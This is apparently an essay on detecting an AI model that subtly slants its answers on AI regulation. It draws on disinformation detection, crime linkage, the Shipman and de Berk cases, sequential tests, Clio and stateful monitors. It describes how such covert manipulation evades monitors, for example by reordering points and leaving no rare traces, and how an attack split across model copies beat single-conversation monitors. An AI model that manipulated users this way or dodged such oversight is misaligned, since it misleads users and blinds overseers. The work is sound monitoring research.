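In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested detectors on campaigns written by a language model. They added the campaigns to real messages from up to 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app where channels broadcast to subscribers. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. Every invented channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four that pushed a fictional story, such as a claim that a relief group was diverting aid convoys. Because the researchers had added the campaigns themselves, they knew exactly which channels were part of one.

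The detectors looked for different kinds of matches. The most sophisticated one used a model that represents sentences as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings in either English or Russian. To turn matches into a tie between two channels, most of the detectors computed:

*tie strength = matching posts / √(posts by one channel × posts by the other)*

Without this division, large news channels ranked above the campaigns, because channels that cover the same events inevitably publish many similar posts. The table shows how well each detector separated campaign channels from real ones:

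| What the detector matches | AUROC in favourable conditions | AUROC after a change of tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 100%, copied posts | 36–53%, paraphrased posts |
| Posting time | 95–97%, posts within five minutes | 42–54%, posts spread over six hours |
| Shared links | 100%, posts with a link | No better than guessing, posts without one |
| Similar words | 86–93%, paraphrases with distinctive names | 74–80%, vague stories without such names |
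| Similar meaning | 100%, four campaign posts a day | 87–94%, one vague post a day |

The detector could still link a campaign's channels by the similar meaning of their posts when the posts were paraphrased, staggered in time or translated. It found the channels as easily when half wrote in Russian and half in English as when they all used one language.

Quiet campaigns were much harder to find than one would expect from their AUROC. An analyst who read the ten highest-scoring channels would have found, on average, only one from a quiet campaign that paraphrased a vague story, and usually none when each channel retold the story in its own style. The campaign channels ranked above most real channels, but below the real ones that most resembled one another.

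Lowering the threshold to catch these campaigns would also put some political communities under more suspicion than others. To catch 80% of the channels in the quiet campaign with varied styles, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the real channels. It flagged about 30% of those offering "alternative" geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones, though some of these groups were small, with only eight Israeli channels. Channels that relay the same news agencies look alike even when they aren't coordinated.

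Meta is more optimistic about detection. In its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), Meta says that every coordinated network it describes used generative AI in some form. In one network, which originated in Israel and included 1,044 Instagram accounts, automated accounts used AI to write comments suited to each post. Meta says it still found the networks through behavioural signals, technical indicators and links between accounts, which it considers hard to disguise completely, even with AI.

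A platform can see far more of these signals than outside researchers can, so Meta's success doesn't contradict the poor results on Telegram. But Meta's report leaves out any networks that avoided detection, so nobody can calculate recall from it.

In those networks, people still decided what to promote and set up the accounts. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested how much AI agents would coordinate without human guidance. They simulated a social network with 40 ordinary users and 10 campaigners, all AI agents. The campaigners had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. In one setting, they knew only this goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they regularly discussed and agreed on a strategy.

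| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts (1 = same meaning) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what agents re-shared (1 = identical) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Campaigners' re-shares that went to other campaigners | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |

Most of the similarity appeared even when the agents shared only a goal. This matters for the deregulating assistant, whose sessions can't communicate with each other but could all pursue the same goal. The simulation probably exaggerates the effect, though. The campaigners all had the same explicit task, including a hashtag to spread, while the ordinary agents had varied profiles based on real Twitter users. Two answers shaped by a faint preference would have much less in common.

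### When one model writes everything

On social media, an investigator has to show that the same person or group controls separate accounts. With the deregulating assistant, everybody already knows that one model wrote all the answers, so the investigator wants to know why the answers agree. They could agree for innocent reasons, such as a shared style, the same training text or similar questions.

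Antonakaki and Ioannidis also show how badly a similarity detector can fail here. They used one language model to simulate 100 Telegram channels, each imitating a real one, and placed AI-written campaigns among them. The detector based on meaning had found every campaign of this kind among real channels. Among the simulated ones, its AUROC fell to around 60%, and to catch 80% of the campaign channels it had to flag more than half of the innocent ones.

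Part of the reason was that the campaign channels now published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of 10, which diluted the evidence. The larger problem was high background similarity. Even with no campaign present, a typical simulated channel had a similarity score of 6.1, about 40 times the 0.14 of a typical real channel. The simulated channels all reacted to the same news in the same model's style. An assistant's conversations also come from one model, although its users ask about many more subjects than two wars.

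A monitor should therefore ignore most similarity and look for agreement that the users' questions don't explain. Suppose the assistant says in 800 of 10,000 conversations about AI rules that regulation drives start-ups abroad. Whether this is suspicious depends on what people asked. The invented figures below show how often a baseline model would make the same point:

| Question | Baseline rate | Conversations, few about costs | Expected mentions | Conversations, many about costs | Expected mentions |
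|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would this bill cost? | 40% | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 | 560 |
| Can you help with my essay? | 5% | 4,000 | 200 | 4,000 | 200 |
| What does the law require? | 1% | 5,000 | 50 | 4,600 | 46 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 650 | 10,000 | 806 |

If few users asked about costs, 800 mentions are 150 more than expected, which is nearly seven standard deviations of about 22 each. An honest assistant would produce the same 800 mentions if many users asked. A monitor that only counted similar answers would treat the two cases alike.

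Adjusting for what users ask also protects against the assistant's version of the Backfire Trump problem. A campaign group might give its members a prompt to paste into the assistant that asks for a letter opposing a safety bill. The assistant would then write thousands of similar, one-sided letters, all because users had asked for them.

However, this adjustment can hide some manipulation. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis let simulated innocent channels read the campaign's posts, 10 to 15 of them began repeating its stories in their own words, and the detector flagged many of these channels too. Similarly, a user whom the deregulating assistant has persuaded may come back and ask for arguments against the bill, and the monitor will then attribute the one-sided answer to the question. Looking separately at each user's first conversation on the subject would reduce this problem, since the assistant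 has had less chance to shape what the user asks.

### Rare points and the comparison with chance

Giving more weight to rare traces is useful for a monitor too. An obscure example in an answer could be much stronger evidence than the side the answer takes. Suppose the deregulating assistant mentions a little-known report on compliance costs in 1% of its answers about AI rules, and a baseline model does so in 0.01%. Each mention multiplies by 100 the odds that this assistant differs from the baseline, whereas an answer favoring looser rules multiplied them by only 1.1. A thousand of the assistant's conversations would contain about ten mentions, as many as 100,000 conversations with the baseline model.

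In a change from the social media method, the monitor has to measure rarity in the baseline model's answers. If it counted how often the report appears in the suspect assistant's own answers, the assistant would make the report look ordinary by mentioning it often. In this example, the weight would fall from 4 to 2. The monitor should also match points by meaning, as the successful Telegram detector did, so that it recognises the same argument in different words or languages.

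A rare trace shows that the assistant has an unusual habit, which may just be a favourite example from its training text. Rare traces are more suspicious if several unrelated ones all favour looser rules, and if they appear when the user's question gave no reason to mention them. A careful manipulator may leave no rare traces. If the deregulating assistant only changes the order of its paragraphs, its answers will contain only points that an honest assistant would also make.

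The comparison with chance only partly carries over to an AI assistant. A monitor could take the assistant's answers to one kind of question and randomly reassign them between officials and students. If the real answers to officials mention start-ups leaving the country more often than in nearly all of the shuffled versions, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But shuffling would not reveal a lean that applies equally to everyone, so the monitor would still need a baseline from outside the assistant's conversations.

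### Signals with no counterpart

Many of the clues that expose a fake network are missing from an assistant's conversations. In one case in Meta's report, operators in Russia renamed several dormant pages at the same time, just before they launched a campaign aimed at Hungary. In another, operators in Iran used proxy servers and clean devices to avoid leaving technical links between their accounts. An assistant's users create their own accounts and decide when to write, so a burst of conversations at nine in the morning reflects the start of the workday and isn't evidence of coordination by the assistant.

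The deregulating assistant also has no false identity to uncover. It doesn't pretend to be a retired teacher, and its users know they are talking to an AI model. It wouldn't meet Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, since it hides its aim rather than its identity. The question Malkamäki and colleagues ask about disclosure still applies, because users who knew the aim could take it into account.

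Losing these signals matters because Meta is confident that its methods still work against AI largely because of them. On Telegram, where the detectors had only public posts, they missed most of the quiet campaigns. The deregulating assistant is even quieter than those campaigns, whose channels devoted about one post in eleven to their story, whereas the assistant's lean decides the outcome in about one conversation in 50,000.

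The company that runs the assistant can repeat a user's question to it with one detail changed. This is one advantage the company has over social media investigators, who can't ask a suspect account to write a post again under different circumstances.

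## What can be learned from linking one offender to many victims?

Police and health regulators have long dealt with offenders who harm many people separately and leave little to notice in any one case. Their experience suggests that a monitor should count how often the assistant's answers favour one side, compare the count with the number expected, and keep a running total, rather than spend much effort working out which conversations resemble one another. But an innocent person can also have an alarming total, and a Dutch court once wrongly jailed a nurse partly because of one.

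### How investigators link crimes

Crime linkage means inferring from behaviour that the same person committed several offences. It assumes that an offender behaves fairly consistently from one offence to the next, and differently enough from other offenders to stand out. A burglar who always comes in through the skylight is easier to link to his offences than one who always tries the front door, because many other burglars try the front door too.

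Woodhams, Tonkin and colleagues (2019), in *Linking serial sexual offences*, tested the two assumptions together on 3,364 offences from five countries. For most of these, police analysts or researchers had recorded whether each of 166 behaviours was present, such as wearing gloves or giving a false name. The score for a pair of offences was Jaccard's coefficient:

*similarity = behaviours present in both offences / behaviours present in at least one*

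If one offence has 10 recorded behaviours, another has 8, and they share 6, then 12 behaviours occur in at least one offence and the similarity is 6/12, or 0.5. Behaviours missing from both don't count. Otherwise, any two offences would look alike because of the many things neither offender did.

Convictions and DNA had already established which offences had the same offender. The median similarity was 0.44 for pairs with the same offender and 0.24 for pairs with different ones, and the AUROC was 85%. But some pairs of each kind had nothing in common, and others matched completely. Results also varied by country, from 85% in Belgium to 56% in Finland, where the records covered only 42 of the behaviours. *Linking crimes using behavioural clues*, an earlier review by Bennell, Mugford and colleagues (2014), found moderate accuracy in most studies, but accuracy depended heavily on the type of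 crime, the kind of behaviour compared and the jurisdiction.

The deregulating assistant fits neither assumption well. Its method needn't be consistent, since it can put costs first for one user, leave out an exemption for another and choose a gloomy example for a third. Its behaviour isn't distinctive either, because an honest assistant would also favour looser rules in 50 of 100 conversations.

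### What untested rape kits revealed

Most research on crime linkage has used series of offences that ended in a conviction. This probably makes linkage look easier than it is, because police may have solved those series partly because the offender behaved so consistently. When Woodhams and colleagues looked only at unsolved series that DNA had linked, the AUROC fell from 86% to 79%.

A larger correction came from rape kits, the physical evidence that medical staff collect from victims. American police left hundreds of thousands of them untested, often for decades. *Understanding the Geography of Rape through the Integration of Data* (Lovell, Sabo and Dissell, 2022) reports that when two early programmes, in the counties around Detroit and Cleveland, tested their backlogs, between a quarter and a third of the suspects connected to those kits turned out to be serial offenders. Many had attacked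 both strangers and acquaintances, and their victims often differed in age and sometimes in gender.

Lovell and colleagues argue that investigators should search more broadly, because an offender's methods change with opportunity, the victim's reactions and the need to avoid being caught. They don't conclude that behavioural linkage is useless.

A collection of known cases of AI manipulation would have the same bias. People will notice the clumsy cases, so a detector trained on them would learn to recognise clumsiness. To avoid this, researchers need cases they didn't have to spot, such as conversations with a model whose goal they set themselves. The assistant can change its technique more easily than its aim, so the monitor should record which side an answer helps, whatever the technique.

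Online offenders also resemble an AI in that they can approach many people at once. Alexander McCartney, from Northern Ireland, posed as a teenage girl on social media, befriended children and then blackmailed them. In 2024 a Belfast court jailed him for life after he admitted 185 charges involving about 70 children, and investigators believed he had targeted some 3,500. Each child knew of only one conversation, but anyone who read it to the end would have recognised a crime, so a single-conversation monitor could in principle have caught him. The children hid the conversations out of fear and shame, whereas the deregulating assistant's users could show theirs to anyone without raising suspicion.

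### Why false links multiply

Comparing cases in pairs becomes unmanageable as the number of cases grows. Among *n* cases, the number of pairs is:

*pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2*

Ten cases form 45 pairs, a thousand form about 500,000, and a million form about 500 billion. If a method wrongly links only one pair in a million, it will still produce about 500,000 false links among a million conversations.

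No crime linkage method is close to that accurate. At a false-positive rate of 15%, Woodhams and colleagues correctly linked 3,247 pairs of crimes, or 71% of the real ones, but wrongly linked another 532,170, so only about 0.6% of the links were correct. At the same false-positive rate, comparing every pair among a million conversations would produce about 75 billion false links.

False links also connect conversations into clusters. Half a million links among a million conversations is an average of one per conversation. If the links fall at random, small clusters begin to merge into large ones at this density. At two false links per million pairs, about 80% of the conversations would belong to a single cluster, connected directly or through other conversations. An investigator who treated connected cases as a group, as researchers do with social media accounts, would conclude that most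 of the assistant's conversations were part of one campaign.

Filters can greatly reduce the number of comparisons. Police analysts first narrow the search by place, time or what they know about the offender. Similarly, a monitor could compare only conversations on the same subject. If a million conversations fell evenly into 10,000 subjects, there would be about 50 million pairs to compare, and a method that wrongly links one pair in a million would make about 50 false links. Analysts can also rank the pairs and look only at the top of the list, an approach covered in the review *Methods used to link crimes using behaviour* (2024).

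The monitor has little reason to compare answers with each other, because it already knows which AI wrote them. Comparing each of a million answers with a baseline model's answer takes a million comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 500 billion. The closest precedent is therefore a case in which the same person's name was on every record.

### Harold Shipman

In January 2000 a jury convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester, of murdering 15 patients. A public inquiry later identified 215 confirmed victims and 45 probable ones, most of them older women (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004, *Shipman's statistical legacy*). Shipman injected his victims with diamorphine (medical heroin) and then certified that they had died of natural causes.

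One of them, the 65th victim, whom Spiegelhalter and Best call Laura Macey, was 81 and had a bad chest in the cold January of 1986. Shipman was due to visit her at home. At teatime two of her great-grandchildren called and got no answer, and their aunt looked through the window and saw her dead on the sofa. A death like this is not suspicious by itself, since doctors visit ill people of 81 and some of them die. Sixteen years later, the inquiry concluded that Shipman had almost certainly killed her.

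In March 1998 Dr Reynolds, from a neighbouring practice, told the coroner that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. A local undertaker had independently become suspicious. In a confidential inquiry that included a review of some patients' records, the police found nothing to support the concern. That July a woman reported that somebody had forged her late mother's will, which left the estate to Shipman, and this led to his arrest.

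The pattern was obvious once somebody counted the deaths. *Harold Shipman's clinical practice 1974–1998*, an official audit (Baker, 2001), compared Shipman's death certificates with those of local doctors who had similar patients. Shipman had signed 499 in Hyde, while none of the six comparison doctors there had signed more than 210. Baker estimated that Shipman had certified 236 more deaths at home or on practice premises than expected (95% confidence interval 198 to 277). The inquiry later examined the deaths one by one and identified close to that number of victims.

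Baker could also return to individual deaths, because the trial had shown what a murder by Shipman typically looked like. The patient died at home, often in the afternoon, with Shipman present or recently gone, and the certified cause of death fitted the medical history poorly. Records or cremation forms survived for 288 of the deaths Shipman certified between 1985 and 1998. Baker classed 166 of these as highly suspicious and 43 as moderately suspicious.

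A monitor could work in the same order, first finding an excess and then rereading the conversations behind it. The second step would reveal less than it did in Shipman's case, where a laboratory could find diamorphine in a body. No test can show that an AI put the compliance costs in the first paragraph of a particular summary because it was pursuing a goal.

### How the sequential test works

Spiegelhalter and Best ask when regulators could have raised the alarm if they had been counting at the time. Testing the counts as they come in is harder than comparing totals afterwards, because each repeated test increases the probability that an innocent doctor will look guilty by chance.

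During the Second World War, statisticians solved a similar problem for factories that made armaments. Their method, the sequential probability ratio test, updates a total after every observation and raises an alarm if the total crosses a threshold. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied it to Shipman. "Risk-adjusted" means the test allows for how likely each patient was to die anyway.

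The regulator first works out how many deaths to expect, given the patients' ages and the death rates of other doctors. The test then compares two hypotheses, for example that the doctor's death rate is normal and that it is double. If deaths follow the usual random pattern for rare events (a Poisson distribution), the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities is simple:

*running total = 0.693 × observed deaths − expected deaths*

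The number 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, used because the second hypothesis is that the death rate is doubled. Suppose 10 of a doctor's patients are expected to die each year. The total falls by about 3.1 in a year with 10 deaths and rises by about 3.9 in a year with 20.

The threshold depends on which errors the regulator will accept:

*alarm threshold = ln((1 − chance of missing a doubled rate) / chance of a false alarm)*

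The threshold is 2.9 if both chances are 5%, 4.6 if both are 1%, and 13.8 if both are one in a million. The study *Severe head injury in children* used the first two thresholds to monitor death rates in intensive care. The doctor with 20 deaths a year would cross 4.6 in the second year and 13.8 in the fourth. The stated chance of a false alarm covers the whole period of monitoring, however often the regulator checks.

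In this basic version, each normal year lowers the total. After ten normal years it would be about −31, and if the doctor then started killing, the total would take eight years to return to zero. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, describes a version that never lets the total fall below zero, so it responds quickly to a change. But because normal years can no longer build up a negative total, every innocent doctor will eventually set off an alarm if the monitoring goes on long enough. This version is probably still the better one for monitoring an AI, since a model may acquire a goal in an update after years of honest answers.

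The formula for surgeons scores each patient separately, and it can be applied directly to an assistant's answers. Let *p* be the chance that a baseline model, given the same request, would favour looser rules. Let *R* be the factor by which a hidden goal would multiply the odds of such an answer. Then:

*an answer that favours looser rules adds ln(R / (1 − p + Rp))*

*any other answer adds ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp)), which is negative*

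For the deregulating assistant, a rise from 50% to 55% makes *R* about 1.22. If a user asks for arguments against a bill, and the baseline model would favour looser rules 90% of the time, an answer favouring looser rules adds only 0.02 to the assistant's total. If the question would rarely lead to such an answer, with a *p* of 10%, the answer adds 0.18. On evenly balanced questions, the total would rise by an average of 0.005 per answer and reach 13.8 after about 2,800 conversations.

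### When would the alarm have sounded?

The test could have raised an alarm about Shipman at the end of 1985, according to Spiegelhalter and Best. By then he had killed about 64 people, and nearly 200 of his later victims were still alive. But Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that the alarm would have come in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data and on whom he was compared with.

The choice of which deaths to count mattered as much. Baker repeated the audit with all the patients registered with Shipman from 1987, including those other doctors were treating when they died. That analysis found 98 more deaths than expected among women and 12 fewer among men. Counting only the deaths at home that Shipman had certified gave an excess of 199 for 1985 to 1998. The periods differ slightly, but most of the gap is probably because the wider count included many deaths that Shipman had nothing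 to do with. A monitor that counted all of the assistant's answers about politics would dilute a slant in its answers about AI rules in the same way.

Nobody was collecting death rates for individual doctors. *Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) tested whether monitoring them would have worked, using data on 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. Death rates varied more than thirtyfold between doctors, even after adjustment for patients' ages. To avoid flagging too many doctors, the researchers allowed for more variation than chance alone would produce, which statisticians call *overdispersion*.

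A threshold designed to detect a moderate increase in death rates flagged 33 doctors, and a stricter one flagged 12. Shipman was on both lists, though his figures weren't the most extreme. The other 11 doctors on the shorter list had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their death rates. If the same proportions had been flagged among the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales, about 320 would have needed investigating at the stricter threshold, or 880 at the looser one.

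A doctor whose patients die slightly more often than expected every year will eventually stand out statistically, even if the cause is innocent. In the early 1990s Shipman had about 10 more deaths a year than expected, which was 1.7 standard deviations above normal, as Thomas explains in *Could maths have caught Shipman?* One such year is unremarkable, but seven in a row add up to 4.5 standard deviations. A doctor who looks after a large nursing home could accumulate a similar excess innocently. By 1998 Shipman's excess was nearly 40 deaths, or 6.6 standard deviations in a single year, which is much harder to explain by the mix of patients.

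A monitor would need a similar allowance, because honest models also differ from one another. If *τ* is the typical size of an innocent difference from the baseline, then:

*strength of the evidence = lean / √(p(1 − p)/n + τ²)*

With two million conversations, a lean of 5 points is about 141 standard deviations if the test makes no allowance for honest models differing from the baseline. If they typically differ from it by 2 points on a subject, the same lean is only 2.5 standard deviations, and more conversations will not raise that number.

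Aylin and colleagues could estimate *τ* from a thousand doctors, but there are only a handful of major AI developers. The monitor could instead compare subjects, with each subject taking the place of a doctor. It would measure how far the assistant departs from the baseline on thousands of subjects, from tenancy law to vaccination schedules, and check whether AI regulation stands out. Health regulators already run far more tests than this would take. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (2011) describes monitoring over 200,000 indicators at once for excess deaths. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes a national system for English hospitals that keeps running totals for 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at each of about 135 hospital trusts, or more than 16,000 totals.

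Spiegelhalter and Best thought monitoring doctors' practices this way was feasible, but only as a screening tool. They wanted a cautious, staged investigation after any alarm, because they expected many alarms to have innocent causes.

### Lucia de Berk

The case of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse, shows what can happen when people treat such an alarm as proof. After a baby died at a children's hospital in The Hague in 2001, staff noticed how often she had been on duty when patients died or needed resuscitation. A court sentenced her to life imprisonment in 2003, after hearing that the chance of an innocent nurse being present at so many incidents was 1 in 342 million. The appeal judges said their own verdict did not depend on this number, but the belief that her presence could not be a coincidence had shaped the case from the start. She was acquitted in 2010, after a review of the medical evidence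 gave no good reason to think that anybody had murdered these patients.

The worst mistake in the case against the nurse Lucia de Berk was in how the data were collected. Staff decided which incidents were suspicious after they had begun to suspect her, and they knew when she had worked. A death during her shift was therefore more likely to be counted than a similar death during someone else's. Checking the total number of deaths would have helped. Shipman's total was too high, whereas fewer children had died on de Berk's ward while she worked there than in a similar period before.

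A monitor could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose an honest assistant gives 10,000 answers about AI rules, half favouring tighter rules and half favouring looser ones. The grader knows what the investigators suspect, and misreads one in ten of the answers favouring tighter rules as subtly favouring looser ones. The count becomes 5,500 to 4,500, a lean of 5 points. That is ten standard deviations from an even split, and exactly what the deregulating assistant would have produced. To prevent this, the grader should see answers from the suspect and baseline models mixed together, without knowing which model wrote each answer or what the investigators suspect.

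The calculation was also wrong. The court's expert worked out a probability for each of three wards and multiplied them to get 1 in 342 million. Multiplying makes anyone who has worked in enough places look guilty. A nurse with an ordinary result on each of 20 wards, one that half of all nurses would match or exceed, would end up with a probability of about one in a million. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining such results, would have given about 1 in 1.6 million for the three wards. When statisticians later also corrected the data and allowed for ordinary differences between nurses, some of their results were around 1 in 25. An investigator who tests an assistant on 20 subjects and multiplies the results would make the same error as the court's expert.

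Even a correct calculation would have given only the chance of such a coincidence if the nurse was innocent. People easily confuse this with the chance that she *was* innocent given the coincidence, which depends on prevalence, as a monitor's precision does. If one nurse in a million is a killer, and one innocent nurse in 10,000 has an equally alarming record, about 100 innocent nurses have such a record for every killer.

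The Royal Statistical Society's *Dealing with uncertainty in medical murder cases* (2022) lists innocent explanations for a cluster of deaths besides coincidence, including sicker patients, new treatments and changes in staffing. In some hospitals most deaths occur in the morning, so a nurse who usually works mornings will be present at more of them. The report notes that even defendants overlook such explanations. For an AI assistant, the equivalent might be a new button in a tax program that sends it thousands of questions from small businesses, all worried about costs.

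### Complaints that wait for a second one

Before Shipman's arrest, a doctor, an undertaker and a patient's daughter each had reason to suspect him, but each knew only some of the evidence. A *reporting escrow* connects such people by holding a complaint in confidence and releasing it only if someone else complains about the same person. Callisto, an American non-profit, built one for sexual assault at universities. A student identifies the attacker by something unique, such as a phone number or a social media profile. If a second student enters the same identifier, the system detects the match and an adviser can contact both students about their options, so neither has to be the only accuser.

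Users of an AI assistant don't face the same risk in complaining. Matching their complaints by name would be useless, because they would all name the same assistant. The escrow would have to match complaints by subject and direction, such as "it pushed me towards opposing the safety bill". It would also need a much higher threshold than two. If one in 10,000 of the deregulating assistant's two million yearly conversations about AI rules led to a complaint, it would receive 200 complaints a year, and an honest assistant would receive about as many.

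The greater difficulty is that users may not know they were steered, just as many participants in the experiment by Tang and colleagues missed advertisements that were disclosed on screen. Using an escrow to ask users "Were you manipulated?" would mostly collect complaints from people who disliked an answer.

This would distort the count, possibly enough to suggest the opposite lean. Suppose three quarters of the people who ask about AI rules want looser ones, and users complain only about answers that go against their own view. Then 75% of complaints about an honest assistant would accuse it of favouring *tighter* rules, and so would 71% of complaints about the deregulating assistant. Among 200 complaints, that 4-point difference could easily be chance.

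Users could instead report what they can observe. A founder might discover that a bill exempts small companies, which the assistant had not mentioned when describing the bill's costs to start-ups. An official might notice that a draft argued for one side when they had asked for a neutral one. Someone who wrote down an opinion before a long conversation could report that it had changed, even without knowing why.

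Reports like these are more useful as leads than as statistics. If 12 unconnected users report that the assistant left out the same exemption, an investigator can give the same request to the assistant and a baseline model a thousand times each and compare how often they leave it out. This test also protects against a campaign group that floods the escrow with false complaints, because the two models would then omit the exemption at similar rates. But the users most likely to send such a report are those who checked the bill themselves, and a slanted summary probably affected them least.

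## What must the monitor remember, and how would it be built and tested?

The monitor has to record which side each answer favoured, and enough about the request and the user to work out how often an honest assistant would have favoured the same side. Existing systems that pool conversations record other things, because their builders wanted to catch people who misuse AI, but parts of those systems could still help catch the deregulating assistant. The builders of the finished monitor could measure how small a lean it can detect by planting leans of known size in test conversations.

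### A record of each conversation

Suppose an official asks the deregulating assistant to summarise a bill on safety testing. The monitor could keep this record of the conversation:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Neutral summary of a bill | Groups requests that call for similar answers |
| Decision and options | AI safety testing: tighter or looser rules | Defines the sides to count |
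| Side favoured, and how strongly | Looser, slightly | Measures the lean |
| Omissions | Exemption for small companies | Shows a slant in what the answer leaves out |
| Kind of user | Official, no stated opinion | Shows whether the lean affects only some people |
| Baseline rate | Looser in 50% of answers to this request | Gives the share to expect without a goal |
| Date and model version | 3 March, version 2 | Shows whether the lean began with an update |

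The baseline rate isn't in the conversation. The monitor has to estimate it by giving the same request to a baseline model several times.

Language models can fairly reliably record which side a reply favours, at least when the options are clear. Jiang and colleagues had two models judge whether each reply pushed a particular option, and the judges' agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their agreement on whether a reply exploited the customer's situation was only 0.60. The two human annotators also agreed more about pushing than about exploitation. Agreeing on which side an answer favours seems easier than agreeing on whether it is manipulative, and the monitor only needs to record the side. But these judges knew which option to look for. A bill summary doesn't come with two labelled options, so agreement would probably be lower.

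Omissions are harder to record because the monitor can't tell from an answer alone what was left out. It would have to compare the summary with the bill, or with a baseline model's summaries of the same bill.

A monitor that recorded only how suspicious each answer looks would be simpler, but it would lose the direction of the slant. Suppose two assistants each give 10,000 answers about AI rules, and each slants 500 of them enough to look faintly suspicious. One slants 250 towards stricter rules and 250 towards looser ones, while the other slants all 500 towards looser rules. Both would get the same scores, although only the second favours one side overall. If the slant is too slight to affect the scores at all, pooling any number of them won't reveal it.

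### Clustering conversations after the fact

Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn how people use its Claude models without having staff read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works in five steps:

1. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done.
2. Clio converts one of these answers into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups conversations with similar numbers into clusters.
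3. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
4. Clio arranges the clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen and work down to thousands.
5. The analyst browses the clusters on a map, and can colour them by other properties, such as language or how often the model refused.

Clio identified the right category for 94% of 19,476 invented conversations whose subjects the researchers knew, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, processing a year of the deregulating assistant's conversations about AI rules would cost about $1,000.

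Clio has exposed coordination that no single conversation revealed. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the size of the cluster led staff to investigate the accounts, conclude that they were coordinating abuse, and remove them. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes Clio as part of how the company studies the use of its products.

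Those accounts stood out because of their requests. The deregulating assistant's users ask ordinary questions, so Clio would group the assistant's slanted summaries with other bill summaries, and their placement wouldn't surprise an analyst.

To find the lean, the model in Clio's first step would also have to answer a question about the reply, such as which side it favoured. The analyst could then compare the assistant's answers with a baseline model's answers within each cluster of requests. Tamkin and colleagues used a similar comparison to find mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters where the ratings and the flags did not match. They found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and that they flagged harmless conversations about the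 combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding rare ones. A slant in every answer about AI rules would be common within its cluster of conversations, so Clio's design suits that case fairly well. If the assistant slanted its answers only for a few officials, their conversations would be lost among everyone else's unless the analyst also separated users by occupation.

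### Combining suspicion across accounts

An analyst browsing Clio's clusters may find an attack only after it has succeeded. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that combines evidence from many accounts while an attack is still going on (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026). The monitor is "stateful" because it keeps information from earlier conversations and uses it to assess new ones.

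To test it, they first built an attack that needed such a monitor. A supervising model split a hacking exercise into pieces that looked like routine engineering, such as listing the files in a folder, and gave each piece to a separate copy of GPT-5.2, so no copy saw the whole task. An ordinary single-conversation monitor caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

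The stateful monitor handles each new request as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system converts the conversation into a list of numbers and finds the most similar cluster of earlier conversations, from any account. If none is similar enough, it starts a new cluster.
3. It stores the conversation and its score in that cluster, leaving out duplicates.
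4. It calls in a second language model if the request has a high score, or if the cluster has accumulated enough moderately suspicious conversations. To check the cluster, it adds up a fixed number of the highest scores and compares the sum with a threshold.
5. The second model reads the request together with the most suspicious conversations in the cluster, and allows or refuses it.

Comparing a request with a summary of each cluster takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. For about 99% of requests, the extra delay was negligible.

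Brown and colleagues hid the attacks among real and simulated records of innocent use. With ten innocent conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 81–87% of attack campaigns and refused something in 2.4–3.1% of innocent conversations (its false-positive rate). The ordinary monitor caught 75% with a false-positive rate of 2.7%. With a hundred innocent conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, both with a false-positive rate of 1.5%. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, so these figures don't show what share of individual harmful conversations each monitor caught.

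At the higher ratio, the stateful monitor could also catch 85% of campaigns, but its false-positive rate rose to 4.3%. The ordinary monitor had a false-positive rate of 9.0% when it caught the same share. These gains are useful, but harm was far more common in the tests than manipulation by the deregulating assistant would be. The assistant's lean decides the outcome in about one conversation in 50,000, which is 500 times rarer than the attacks in the harder test.

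The low score of each example is a bigger obstacle than rarity to using this monitor against a lean, though. Suppose the monitor adds up the ten highest scores in a cluster. Ten moderately suspicious requests that score 0.4 each add up to 4. If every slanted bill summary scores 0.02, the ten highest add up to 0.2, even after a million summaries, so the second model would never read them.

### Attacks spread over many sessions

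*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compares three ways of giving a language model evidence from many sessions. Its benchmark has 26 attack scenarios, each spread over several sessions. In one, the attacker asks an assistant to describe some configuration files, then to summarise one of them in a later session, and finally to send the summary to an outside address. Another 28 are innocent, but half of those resemble attacks, for example because a long run of routine approvals ends with one more request.

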